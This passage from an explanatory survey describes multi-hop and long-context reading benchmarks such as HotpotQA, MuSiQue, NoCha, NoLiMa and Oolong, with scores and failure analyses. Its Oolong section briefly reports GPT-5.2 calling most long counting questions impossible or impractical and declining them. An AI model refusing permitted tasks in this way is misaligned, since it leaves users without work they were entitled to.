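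Answering a question like this requires inference across sources, but it is easier than the kale example because the reader knows from the question that a link exists and what kind of thing to look for. Someone who reads one page about kale and another about calcium has to notice the connection unprompted.

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. As with SQuAD, crowd workers wrote them from Wikipedia, but each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two articles and had to ask something that required both. About 80% are bridge questions like the one about Radiohead, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). For these, a program paired articles when the opening paragraph of one linked to the other, since a link usually means the subjects are related. The other 20% are comparison questions about two similar things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe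 Bryant played for more NBA teams. The program drew those pairs from 42 lists of similar things.

A carelessly written comparison question can be answered from only one article. If the question is whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC comes from the UK, a reader who learns that Iron Maiden is British doesn't need the article on AC/DC. Yang and colleagues therefore had workers write some comparisons as yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

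The HotpotQA researchers tested a program modelled on the leading systems of the time in two conditions. In the easier one, it received the two paragraphs needed to answer the question, mixed with eight others that shared words with the question. In the harder one, it had to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles.

| F1 of the 2018 program | Ten paragraphs supplied | Search of all Wikipedia |
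|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions | 59.1 | 30.4 |
| Comparison questions | 55.1 | 50.7 |

Having to search for the articles halved the score on bridge questions but lowered it much less on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both of its subjects, so searching for the question's words finds both articles. A bridge question leaves out the linking name, which a program has to work out before it can search for the second article. People scored 91.4, but that figure overstates human performance because the answers came from the workers who had written the questions.

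### Answering a two-hop question in one hop

Yang and colleagues estimated from a sample that only about 6% of the questions could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. A year later, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) showed in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that a program could often answer without one of the reasoning steps.

One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve at Lomako, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects. The intended route has two steps. One paragraph explains that the reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo, and another gives the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But a program can also get there as follows:

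1. The question asks for the former name of an animal.
2. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.
3. That paragraph gives one former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so the program copies it.

The program never uses the paragraph about the reserve, and it would give the same answer if the reserve protected okapis.

To find out how often this works, Min and colleagues built a program that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model from Google, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, propose an answer from each and estimate how likely each paragraph was to contain the answer. It then gave the answer from the highest-rated paragraph. The program reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system, which could use all ten paragraphs together. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the program still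 scored 52.1.

People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs, and the other was missing one of the two paragraphs that each question supposedly required. The first group scored 87.4 and the second 82.1.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand to see why this was possible. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35 cases, including the bonobo question, the other eight paragraphs were too unlike the right one to mislead a reader. Another 26 questions contained a description that the reader could ignore. One asked which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder, so the description was unnecessary. Eight questions had only one hop, and four had faulty or ambiguous answers. The earlier estimate of 6% was much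 lower partly because it did not account for the process of elimination that a set of ten paragraphs allows.

Comparison questions were a better test, because the program scored only slightly above chance on them. One example asked whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

Making the extra paragraphs more misleading did not prevent the shortcut, and neither did adding more of them. When Min and colleagues replaced the eight extra paragraphs with ones that their own program rated as likely to contain the answer, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on paragraphs chosen this way, its score rose to 60.1, even though it still read one paragraph at a time. With 500 paragraphs from a search, plus the two right ones, the program scored 53.1.

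### How MuSiQue makes each step depend on the last

The HotpotQA workers had written whole questions, and nobody had checked whether each hop was necessary. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, instead took single-hop questions from five existing collections, including SQuAD, and joined them into chains. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" contains that name, so the two combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

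The chains have two to four hops. One four-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied a city that the reader has to identify through a series of clues:

1. Marie Antoinette brought the Louis XVI style to court.
2. Her mother was Maria Theresa.
3. Maria Theresa died in Vienna.
4. Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805.

Trivedi and colleagues used a trained question-answering model to remove chains with a way round. They blanked out the linking name in a later question and gave the model the rest, along with the paragraphs. If it still found the answer, that step did not depend on the one before, and they discarded the pair. The bonobo question would probably have failed here, since "What is the former name of [blank]?" has an obvious answer when only one paragraph is about an animal. They also checked whether the model could answer without any paragraphs. In symbols, a good question satisfies two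 conditions:

M(qᵢ without aⱼ, C) ≠ aᵢ for every step i that depends on an earlier step j

M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ for every step i

M is the model's answer, qᵢ is the question at step i, aᵢ is its correct answer, and C is the set of paragraphs. People then wrote each surviving chain as one natural question. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question comes with 20 paragraphs, some chosen to mislead.

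The basic version of MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions. A stricter version, with about 50,000, pairs each question with an unanswerable copy. Trivedi and colleagues made the copy by removing the paragraphs that mention one of the linking names, so that one step no longer had an answer. A system has to answer the original and recognize that the copy has no answer. This catches programs that skip to the last step, because they will answer the copy just as confidently.

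On MuSiQue, the gap between people and machines was three times as large as on earlier tests of this kind, and a program that reasoned in single hops scored 30 points lower. Some of the wider gap may reflect longer chains, since HotpotQA stops at two hops. The single-hop program's lower score is better evidence that the construction worked. However, the filter could only remove shortcuts that a 2021 model could find.

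### The arithmetic of chained steps

Long chains are hard even for a system that is good at every step. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ, which falls quickly as the chain grows.

| Success at each step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
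| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 35% |

A system that is right 95% of the time at each step completes four steps correctly 81% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes six steps correctly 53% of the time.

Trivedi and colleagues used the same formula to explain why shortcuts are a serious problem for long questions. Let r be the probability that a program can answer the last step without the earlier ones. Unlike pᵏ, r doesn't fall as the chain grows. At 90% per step, a program that works through all four steps of a question succeeds 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time would score higher. Test designers therefore have to keep r below pᵏ, which becomes harder with every added step.

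Multiplying per-step accuracies works only if errors are independent, and often they aren't. A question about a famous person may have plenty of clear text for every step, while one about an obscure village may not. If a system always gets the steps right in half the questions and gets them right 80% of the time in the other half, its average is still 90% per step, but it completes six-step chains 63% of the time instead of 53%.

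The rule also assumes that a system never goes back to correct a step. A system that checks each step and retries when something looks wrong can do much better. Suppose that steps succeed 90% of the time, that a check catches 80% of the mistakes without rejecting any right answers, and that a second attempt also succeeds 90% of the time. Each step then succeeds 97.2% of the time, and all six steps succeed 84% of the time. This only works if the check catches the mistake and the second attempt doesn't repeat it. A model that misread a paragraph once may well misread it the same way on the second attempt.

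*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that splits a MuSiQue question into hops, has a language model check each result, and keeps the results that pass while redoing the rest of the chain. It also rejects a final answer that repeats a name from the question or a name that links the hops, and any answer without a number to a "when" question. These checks catch answers of the wrong kind but would miss a wrong year. A last check compares the answer with the approved steps, which does not help if one of those steps is wrong.

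### Two facts in two languages

MuSiQue's protection against shortcuts has weakened as models have improved. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, started with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,417 from MuSiQue. They discarded every question that their models could answer with at least one of the required documents missing, which left 1,312 of the 3,417. Even among the three- and four-hop questions in the MuSiQue set, which *ConRAG* counts as 1,165, only 509 remained. Trivedi and colleagues had already filtered the MuSiQue questions for shortcuts, but newer models are better at guessing from partial evidence and retain a great deal of Wikipedia from training.

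Meng and colleagues gave the remaining questions to several models, concentrating on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They supplied only the documents each question required, so the model didn't have to search for them. With everything in English, its F1 was 56.1 on two-hop questions, 48.8 on three-hop questions and 40.5 on four-hop questions. If 56.1 were the success rate for two independent steps, multiplying would give about 42 for three hops and 31 for four. The scores fell more slowly than that, though F1 is only a rough substitute for a success rate. Gemma 3 is a mid-sized model, and the filter had removed many of the easier questions, so the strongest models of 2026 would very probably score higher on the original tests.

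In the main experiment, Meng and colleagues put the two facts into different languages. They had a language model translate the questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the language of each document separately. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations between 2.4 and 2.6 out of 3. In the paper's running example, an English document identifies Shirley Temple as the actress who played a certain film role, and a French one gives the government post she later held.

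| Gemma 3's F1 on two-hop questions | English questions | Average over five question languages |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents in the question's language | 56.1 | 44.9 |
| Only the linking document in another language | 55.5 | 45.2 |
| Only the document with the answer in another language | 48.6 | 42.1 |
| Both documents in other languages | 48.2 | 43.0 |

The second row helps distinguish trouble combining facts from trouble translating them. Its two facts are in different languages, so the score should have dropped if the model had trouble joining facts across languages, but it barely changed. The score fell when the document with the answer was in another language, because the model then had to find the answer in foreign text and express it in the language of the question. The other models showed the same pattern, with larger losses. Chinese questions were an exception, because Gemma 3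 did better on them when both documents were in other languages, which narrows the gap between the averages.

Translating the final answer was only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted 2,500 of Gemma's answers by type of error, and factual errors and incomplete answers were the most common. Answers in the wrong language became more frequent when the documents were in other languages, but mainly for Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions. Meng and colleagues concluded that the loss came mostly from faulty reasoning about the foreign text. However, a label such as "factual error" could apply to either faulty reasoning or a simple misreading of the second document.

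Meng and colleagues also asked Gemma 3 about each hop separately. With mixed languages, it could not name the link when asked directly for up to a third of the two-hop questions it had answered correctly. For example, it might correctly say what post the actress had held but fail to say who had played the role. The bonobo shortcut doesn't explain this, because the filter had removed questions that didn't need the linking document. The researchers also measured how much each document contributed to the answer, and the linking document accounted for at least a third. The model evidently used information from that document that it couldn't give as an answer.

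The opposite failure, in which Gemma 3 answered both steps correctly one at a time but got the full question wrong, was less common. It made up 5% to 11% of errors when languages were mixed and 3% to 18% when they weren't, which again suggests that the language barrier did not make combining harder. Telling the model to think step by step corrected only some of these cases. Giving it the two smaller questions in order worked much better, raising F1 on the failed cases from 7 to 40. But Meng and colleagues took those smaller questions from the test itself, and a person with a real problem would have to work them out first.

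### Whole reports and papers

HotpotQA and MuSiQue use individual paragraphs from Wikipedia. Newer tests use whole documents, and some require many of them at once. MoNaCo, from 2025, contains natural questions whose answers are spread over dozens of Wikipedia pages. Loong, from 2024, uses financial reports, legal documents and academic papers, with an average of eleven documents per question. By design, every document supplied is relevant, so a program can't answer by picking out two useful ones and ignoring the rest.

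In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the longest English part of Loong, which has 102 questions with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text each. With all the documents in its context window, the model scored 68.0 out of 100, and 31% of its answers were perfect. With ordinary retrieval, it scored 33.0.

*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) reports a similar drop within single documents. Each of its 11,857 questions concerns one scientific paper and requires combining passages, tables and figures from different parts of it. Gemini 3 scored well when it had the whole paper and much worse when a retrieval program supplied the three pages that looked most relevant. Language models graded the answers in both studies, so small differences would mean little, but the drops in both were large.

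*XL-DocBench* (2026) reports more mixed results for retrieval. It has 1,519 questions about long professional documents such as annual reports and clinical guidelines, and 165 of the questions draw on more than one document. Some documents are more than a thousand pages long. Human experts checked every answer and marked the pages that support it.

| Test and model | Whole text supplied | With retrieval |
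|---|---|---|
| Loong, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score out of 100 | 68.0 | 33.0 |
| BRIDGE, Gemini 3, accuracy mark out of 5 | 4.15 | 2.38 |
| XL-DocBench, GPT-5.4, share correct | 37.3% | 32.2%, 35.0% or 44.0%, depending on the retrieval system |

The 44.0% was the highest score on XL-DocBench. The highest without retrieval was 39.8%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Both models date from early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The test was also meant to be hard. Its designers discarded questions that a model could answer without the documents. After the experts verified 2,104 questions, further filtering removed 585, mostly for being too easy. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean such a system gets most ordinary questions about an annual report wrong.

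Failure to find the evidence caused the largest losses. Retrieval did fairly well on Loong when the answer was a single fact in one document, scoring 69.7 against 86.6 with the full text. When the task was to sort items from all the documents into groups, it scored 15.4 against 67.1. A search that returns a fixed number of passages is bound to miss some documents when all of them matter. The overall score stayed at 32.8 even when the model could search repeatedly. Akay and colleagues raised it to 58.1 by assigning a separate agent to each document and having another model merge the reports. This cost 38% as much as putting everything in the context window.

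Models did not consistently score lower on questions that needed several documents or more reasoning steps (hops). On XL-DocBench, GPT-5.4 without retrieval did better on questions that drew on several documents (43.0%) than on questions about one (36.6%), while Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse. The two groups contain different questions, so this doesn't show that combining documents makes a question easier. On BRIDGE, strong models scored about the same on questions with three or more hops as on questions with two. The location of the evidence mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 4.7 when all the evidence was on the first two pages of a paper, but 3.9 when some of it was on pages 11 to 20.

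Calculation caused fewer problems than keeping track of many items. On XL-DocBench, the best system correctly answered 55% of the questions that changed an assumption and asked what would follow. The best scores were lower on questions that asked which items belonged to one set but not another (36.4%) and on questions that required complete coverage (30.8%). Comparisons were also difficult, and were the hardest type of question on BRIDGE, where most models scored lower on answers that depended on tables than on those that depended on text. On Loong, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.7 on comparisons even with the full text, though there were only 15 of them.

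Combining several agents can make up for some of these weaknesses. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 160 test questions written by people, each about a single document. The documents were of eight kinds, including reports, maps and comics. To answer one sample question, the reader must find the murder in a comic book, trace the places mentioned before it, and name the last state before the one where it happens. On their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 37.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 25.6%. The winning team combined several agents and reached 60.0%. Many of the questions depend on pictures, so some errors were probably failures to see something on the page.

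Retrieval can also make a model less likely to report that an answer is missing. When given the text itself, GPT-5.4 correctly declined to answer 71% of the XL-DocBench questions whose documents contain no answer. It declined only 22% with one of the retrieval systems, apparently because partly relevant pages led it to answer. But a model can also score well on these questions by declining too often. GPT-5.2, reading the documents as page images, declined 88% of them but got only 23% of the whole test right.

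## Reading a whole novel: long texts in one sitting

A model that has the whole text in its context window doesn't depend on a search program to find the right page. Most novels now fit. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 67 books that averaged 127,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have windows of a million tokens. But a model that accepts a whole novel may still fail to connect a remark in chapter 3 with a confession in chapter 40.

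### How attention works over a long text

A language model relates one part of a text to another through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, which represents roughly what information would be useful at that point. Every earlier token has a key, a list of the same length that represents roughly what information it offers. The network compares the query with each key to get a match score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

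wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the match score of token i, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s, so a token with a slightly higher score gets a much larger weight. The network uses the weights to average the information stored with all the tokens, so a token with a weight near 1 supplies almost the whole result.

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a text has one relevant token with a score of s, and all the others score 0. The relevant token's weight then depends on the length of the text as follows.

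| Weight of the one relevant token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match (s = 10) | 96% | 69% | 18% |
| Weaker match (s = 7) | 52% | 10% | 1% |

Real models are less fragile than this because they repeat the operation many times in parallel and over dozens of layers, and because they learn during training to produce sharp differences in score. But the example does show why a strong match holds up better than a weak one in a long text.

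The usual test of long windows, called "needle in a haystack", measures how well a model finds strong matches. The tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks for the fact it contains. The question generally repeats words from the sentence, and the sentence looks out of place in the text. GPT-4 Turbo found the hidden sentence every time in texts of 128,000 tokens, according to results that Karpinska and colleagues cite.

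When the text only implies a link between two passages, the match is weaker because they may have no words in common. Aggregation, where the answer depends on many parts of the text, is hard because an average doesn't preserve quantity. For example, 50 complaints among 100 reviews give the same average as 500 among 1,000. A model can get round this by listing the items in its written reasoning, but a long text requires a very long list.

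### NoCha: true and false claims about new novels

Karpinska and colleagues wanted a test that required more than finding a sentence. They asked 23 people, most of them hired online, which new novels they had read, and had them write pairs of claims about those books. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is false because it changes a detail. The collection, NoCha (for "a novel challenge"), has 1,001 pairs. A language model drafted one of the claims in about 30% of the pairs, and a reader wrote or corrected the other.

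Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Changing the characters' names in older novels would not have worked, because when the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts altered this way, it identified the originals and pointed out the changes. The other four books are classics out of copyright, included so that the researchers could publish a sample. They kept the rest private to stop developers from training on it.

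The NoCha website gives this pair, slightly shortened here, from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*:

- True: despite her skills as an Apoth, Nusis can't work out what type of portal the reagents key from Rona's wooden chest opens.
- False: Nusis uses those skills to work out what type of portal the key opens.

Nusis fails because the supposed key is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, as the reader eventually learns. One model labeled the true claim false on the mistaken grounds that the key had not come from Rona's chest. It did not give this reason when judging the false claim, which also places the key in the chest.

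A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. Here the model judged one claim correctly, so it got no credit. Random guessing would score 25% on average, since both guesses are right with probability ½ × ½. A model that accepts every claim would be right half the time but score zero on pairs, because each pair has one true claim and one false one.

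| Model, 2024 | Pairs correct | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The models with freely downloadable weights all scored below 25%. The other models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models' context windows and Gemini refused to process others, probably because of copyright. On the 354 pairs that these other models all judged, GPT-4o still scored highest, at 58.2%.

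To measure how well people do, the researchers hired other readers of six of the books, who judged 148 of 152 claims (97.4%) correctly. The comparable figure for GPT-4o is 77%, its score on single claims, because its 55.8% score is for pairs. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would have got about 95% of pairs right.

### Evidence spread over the whole book

Readers also marked how much of the book a person would need to judge each of 121 pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of them, another 40% needed a longer passage, and the remaining 48% needed the whole book. The models' accuracy was 59.8% on pairs that needed a sentence or two, 47.6% on those that needed a passage and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book.

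A claim about *How to Solve Your Own Murder* shows why the last kind is difficult. The claim, which is true, is that Emily was pregnant with John's child when she disappeared in 1966. For most of the novel, the father could be either of two men. Emily's baby is adopted and later has a daughter, Annie, and near the end John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim because the text never explicitly names the father. This is the same kind of inference as the one about kale and osteoporosis, except that the two statements are hundreds of pages apart in one book.

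The 59.8% score is well below the near-perfect scores on needle tests, even though both tasks require finding only a sentence or so. In a novel, the relevant sentence is surrounded by others about the same people and events, any of which might look like the answer.

Extra text can make a model less accurate even when a claim doesn't depend on it. Four of the books were short story collections, so the researchers could test models on the same claims with either the relevant story alone or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy fell only a little. All the models made mistakes even on single stories, so length explains only part of their trouble with novels.

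Accuracy also varied with the kind of story, averaging 56.4% for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for books set in invented or altered worlds. The historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones, so length can't explain the higher accuracy on them. A more likely reason is that a model can fill gaps in a realistic story with real-world information from its training, but has only the book itself to draw on for an invented world like that of *The Tainted Cup*.

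All of these models are obsolete. *XL-DocBench* tests later ones with 89 questions about narrative literature. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the text directly, each answered 39.3% correctly, close to their scores on annual reports and clinical guidelines. These figures can't show whether models have improved since NoCha, because *XL-DocBench* leaves out easier questions and requires models to produce answers instead of judging claims. They do show that strong models still often failed to answer hard questions about long narratives in early 2026.

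### NoLiMa: questions that share no words with the answer

The claims in NoCha differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes one harder than another. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, isolated one cause of difficulty. They kept the needle test but removed the words that the question and the hidden sentence had shared. In one example, the hidden sentence mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, a reader has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

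GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, answered 99.3% of such questions correctly when the text was very short and 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long, a quarter of the length of an average book in NoCha. At that length, most of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. Since GPT-4o could answer almost every question in a short text, it evidently had the necessary knowledge and could make the inference. Its additional errors in the longer text came from failing to locate the sentence.

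Two variations support this explanation. Models did much better in long texts when the question repeated words from the hidden sentence. They did worse when an irrelevant sentence contained a word from the question, such as "Dresden", which suggests that the shared word drew attention away from Yuki.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) had found that models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. On the harder NoLiMa questions, however, the total length mattered more than where the relevant sentence appeared. Letting a model write out its reasoning helped but did not prevent the decline. On the ten hardest combinations of question and sentence, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from almost 100% on short texts to 31% at 32,000 tokens.

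*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports more recent NoLiMa scores for a small open model, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, along with its scores on a more ordinary question-answering task. It also describes a way to adjust how the network represents each token's position, depending on the question.

| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
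|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| NoLiMa, with adjusted positions | 56.5% | 54.9% | 43.8% | 29.1% |

On the ordinary task, the model kept nearly nine tenths of its accuracy as the text grew eightfold, but on NoLiMa it lost more than half. The adjustment raised the score at every length, but the score still fell as the text grew. This is a small model, and its low score at 4,000 tokens suggests that it often couldn't make the inference regardless of length. The table is therefore a better guide to the effect of length than to what the best systems of 2026 can do.

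*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the NoLiMa design to texts of a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, which exposes lucky guesses. In some versions, a second hidden sentence spells out the connection. In one of these, that sentence contradicts general knowledge, as if the text had placed the Semper Opera House in another city, which shows whether the model is using the text. According to the study's title, the difficulty lies more in finding the evidence than in using it.

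### Oolong: counting over a whole text

In NoLiMa, each question still depends on only one sentence in the text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses questions for which most or all of the text is relevant.

Half of Oolong consists of long lists of short items such as text messages, app reviews and headlines, each with a date and a user number. Every item belongs to a category, for example spam or not spam, but the list doesn't give the category. A model has to work it out and then answer a question about the whole list, such as which category is most common, how many items a category has, or whether it became more frequent after a certain date. The researchers chose categories that are easy to tell apart and removed items that two models both got wrong. They gave partial credit for numerical answers:

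score = 0.75^|error|

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and an answer that is off by five scores about 0.24.

The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours at a time. Fans have counted every dice roll and spell by hand and published the totals. The questions are about those totals, for one episode (55,000 tokens on average) or several. To check whether models had memorized the fans' figures, Bertsch and colleagues asked 100 questions without the transcripts. The best run got six right, apparently by luck or by naming a type of roll that is common in any game.

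| Score out of 100 | List, 8,000 tokens | List, 32,000 | List, 128,000 | One episode, 55,000 | Three episodes, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Every model in the table lost accuracy between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, far below the limit of its window. But newer models can be much better at this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 25.1 on the lists of 128,000 tokens. The successors to all four models in the table may well score even higher.

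The difficulty lay mostly in counting. When the researchers wrote the correct category next to every item, so that a model only had to find and count the relevant ones, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. If small mistakes about categories had been accumulating, the benefit would have grown consistently with the length of the list, but it didn't.

With lists of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room for its written reasoning on 45% of the questions and returned no answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did worse on the lists than random guessing for a similar reason, since it tried to label every item before deciding which ones mattered. Raising the reasoning effort setting on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, helped with short lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

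At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and described the rest as impossible or impractical, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. When GPT-5.2 did answer, it was right more often, 52.8% of the time against 44.5% for GPT-5. Oolong gives no credit for refusing, though someone who needs a reliable figure may prefer a refusal to a wrong number.

No scores from human readers exist for comparison. Someone who had just watched an episode couldn't say how many times the players rolled dice either, and the fans know only because they kept a tally.

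### Developers' figures and independent ones

The figure that developers publish most prominently about long texts is the size of the window. *XL-DocBench* reports that models with windows of 128,000, 256,000 and a million tokens all became less accurate on longer documents when they read the text directly. The decline can't be due only to documents losing their last pages when they exceed the window, because the models with the largest windows also became less accurate.

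Developers also publish scores on their own tests. OpenAI's test, MRCR, hides several similar requests and replies in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce a particular reply, such as the second poem about a subject. According to Bertsch and colleagues, GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR but scored well below the older GPT-5 on Oolong. GPT-5.2's refusals explain much of the difference, but the tasks differ too. MRCR requires a model to find a few passages and put them in order, while a question in Oolong can depend on every line. A high score on MRCR is good evidence that a model can find a clause in a contract, but much weaker evidence that it can count the complaints in a year of customer emails.

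### Splitting the text, taking notes and running code

A program can count the spam in a list of a thousand messages by having a model label each message separately and then adding up the labels with ordinary code. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this method could in theory solve the half of Oolong made of lists. They kept that half in the test because most users paste in a long text and ask their question.

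The method works because each message can be understood alone. But in the game transcripts, players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it an hour later, or decide that it never happened, so a program that counted each mention would get the wrong total. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search and the ability to run code, with up to five steps per question. With these tools, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower than when it read the transcript directly for one episode, and 18 points lower for two. This agent was very simple, and one that worked through the whole transcript in order might do better.

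Akay and colleagues gave each document its own agent, and a coordinator first listed what every agent should look for. The system did particularly well at sorting items from many documents into groups, scoring 55.9, more than three times the score of ordinary retrieval. But only 18.6% of its answers were perfect, well below the figure for a model that had the full text.

The chapters of a novel depend on one another much more than the separate reports and papers in that test, so an agent that has only chapter 30 may not know who "he" is. Notes have a related weakness because they preserve only what seemed important at the time. An agent summarizing the chapter in which Emily's baby is adopted has little reason to record the adoptive family, and without that detail, John's remark to Annie near the end doesn't identify the father. Summarizing the summaries makes this worse, and Akay and colleagues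 note that repeated merging can also amplify invented details.

Karpinska and colleagues also tried giving the model less text to process on NoCha. A keyword search picked out 50 excerpts for each claim, on average 17% of the book. GPT-4o scored 51.0% with the excerpts, compared with 58.2% with the whole book on nearly the same pairs. With excerpts, the score was 73.3% when one or two sentences were enough to check a claim, but only 41.4% when the claim depended on the whole book.

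On the narrative questions in *XL-DocBench*, the choice of system made a large difference.

| Narrative literature, 89 questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text directly | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| SimpleDoc | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| MDocAgent | 29.2% | 20.2% |

SimpleDoc and MDocAgent both find pages for the model to read, and SimpleDoc refines its search as it goes. SimpleDoc beat direct reading by only four or five questions, which could be chance. With MDocAgent, Claude answered 17 fewer questions correctly than it did reading the text directly. So a well-built system can narrow the gap somewhat, but a poorly matched one can lower the score by more than the long text did.

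### Motive, irony and unreliable narrators

Some claims in NoCha require interpretation. In a detective novel by Benjamin Stevenson, a publisher named Wyatt apologizes to Ernest, the narrator. The book never gives the reason, but it strongly implies that Wyatt thinks one of his authors wrote Ernest a bad review. GPT-4o rejected a claim that gave this motive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that described a ghost in a Nora Roberts novel as benevolent, because the text never describes the ghost that way. But the ghost plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit.

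Both models treated something the text left unstated as untrue. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the model to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false according to the text. A cautious person might also apply that rule strictly, though the readers who checked the claims rarely disagreed with the people who wrote them.

Stevenson's narrator also drops hints that only make sense later. He mentions that his book was inspired by a drink with a man who, it turns out, dies of poison. One model found the hints about this death when it judged the true claim in a pair, then denied that any existed when it judged the false one. In another case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped dispose of a body, but cited as evidence a character's lie and a sentence that isn't in the book.

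These are individual examples, and Karpinska and colleagues did not report separate scores for motive, irony or unreliable narrators. NoLiMa and Oolong do not test these at all. Karpinska and colleagues also reworked or settled claims that seemed subjective, because a true-or-false test needs answers that readers agree on. A question such as whether a narrator is deceiving himself may have several defensible answers, and a marker would have to judge the argument for each one.

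Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for 293 claims about seven novels they knew, to see how often a model had reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. This happened in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's correct verdicts, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

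## How much of human writing models have read and how much they keep

Russell predicted that machines would soon have read everything ever written. That is far more text than a context window can hold, so a model can take it in only during training. Some developers now train on more text than all the world's books contain, but most of it comes from the web, and a model can recall only a small part of it afterwards.

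### Counting books and web pages

Google wanted to scan every book in the world, so it tried to count them and arrived at 129,864,880 (Taycher, 2010, *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*). It collected nearly a billion catalogue records from libraries and other suppliers and grouped the ones that seemed to describe the same book. It then removed items that weren't books, such as maps, recordings and T-shirts with book numbers, along with 16 million bound volumes of periodicals and government documents.

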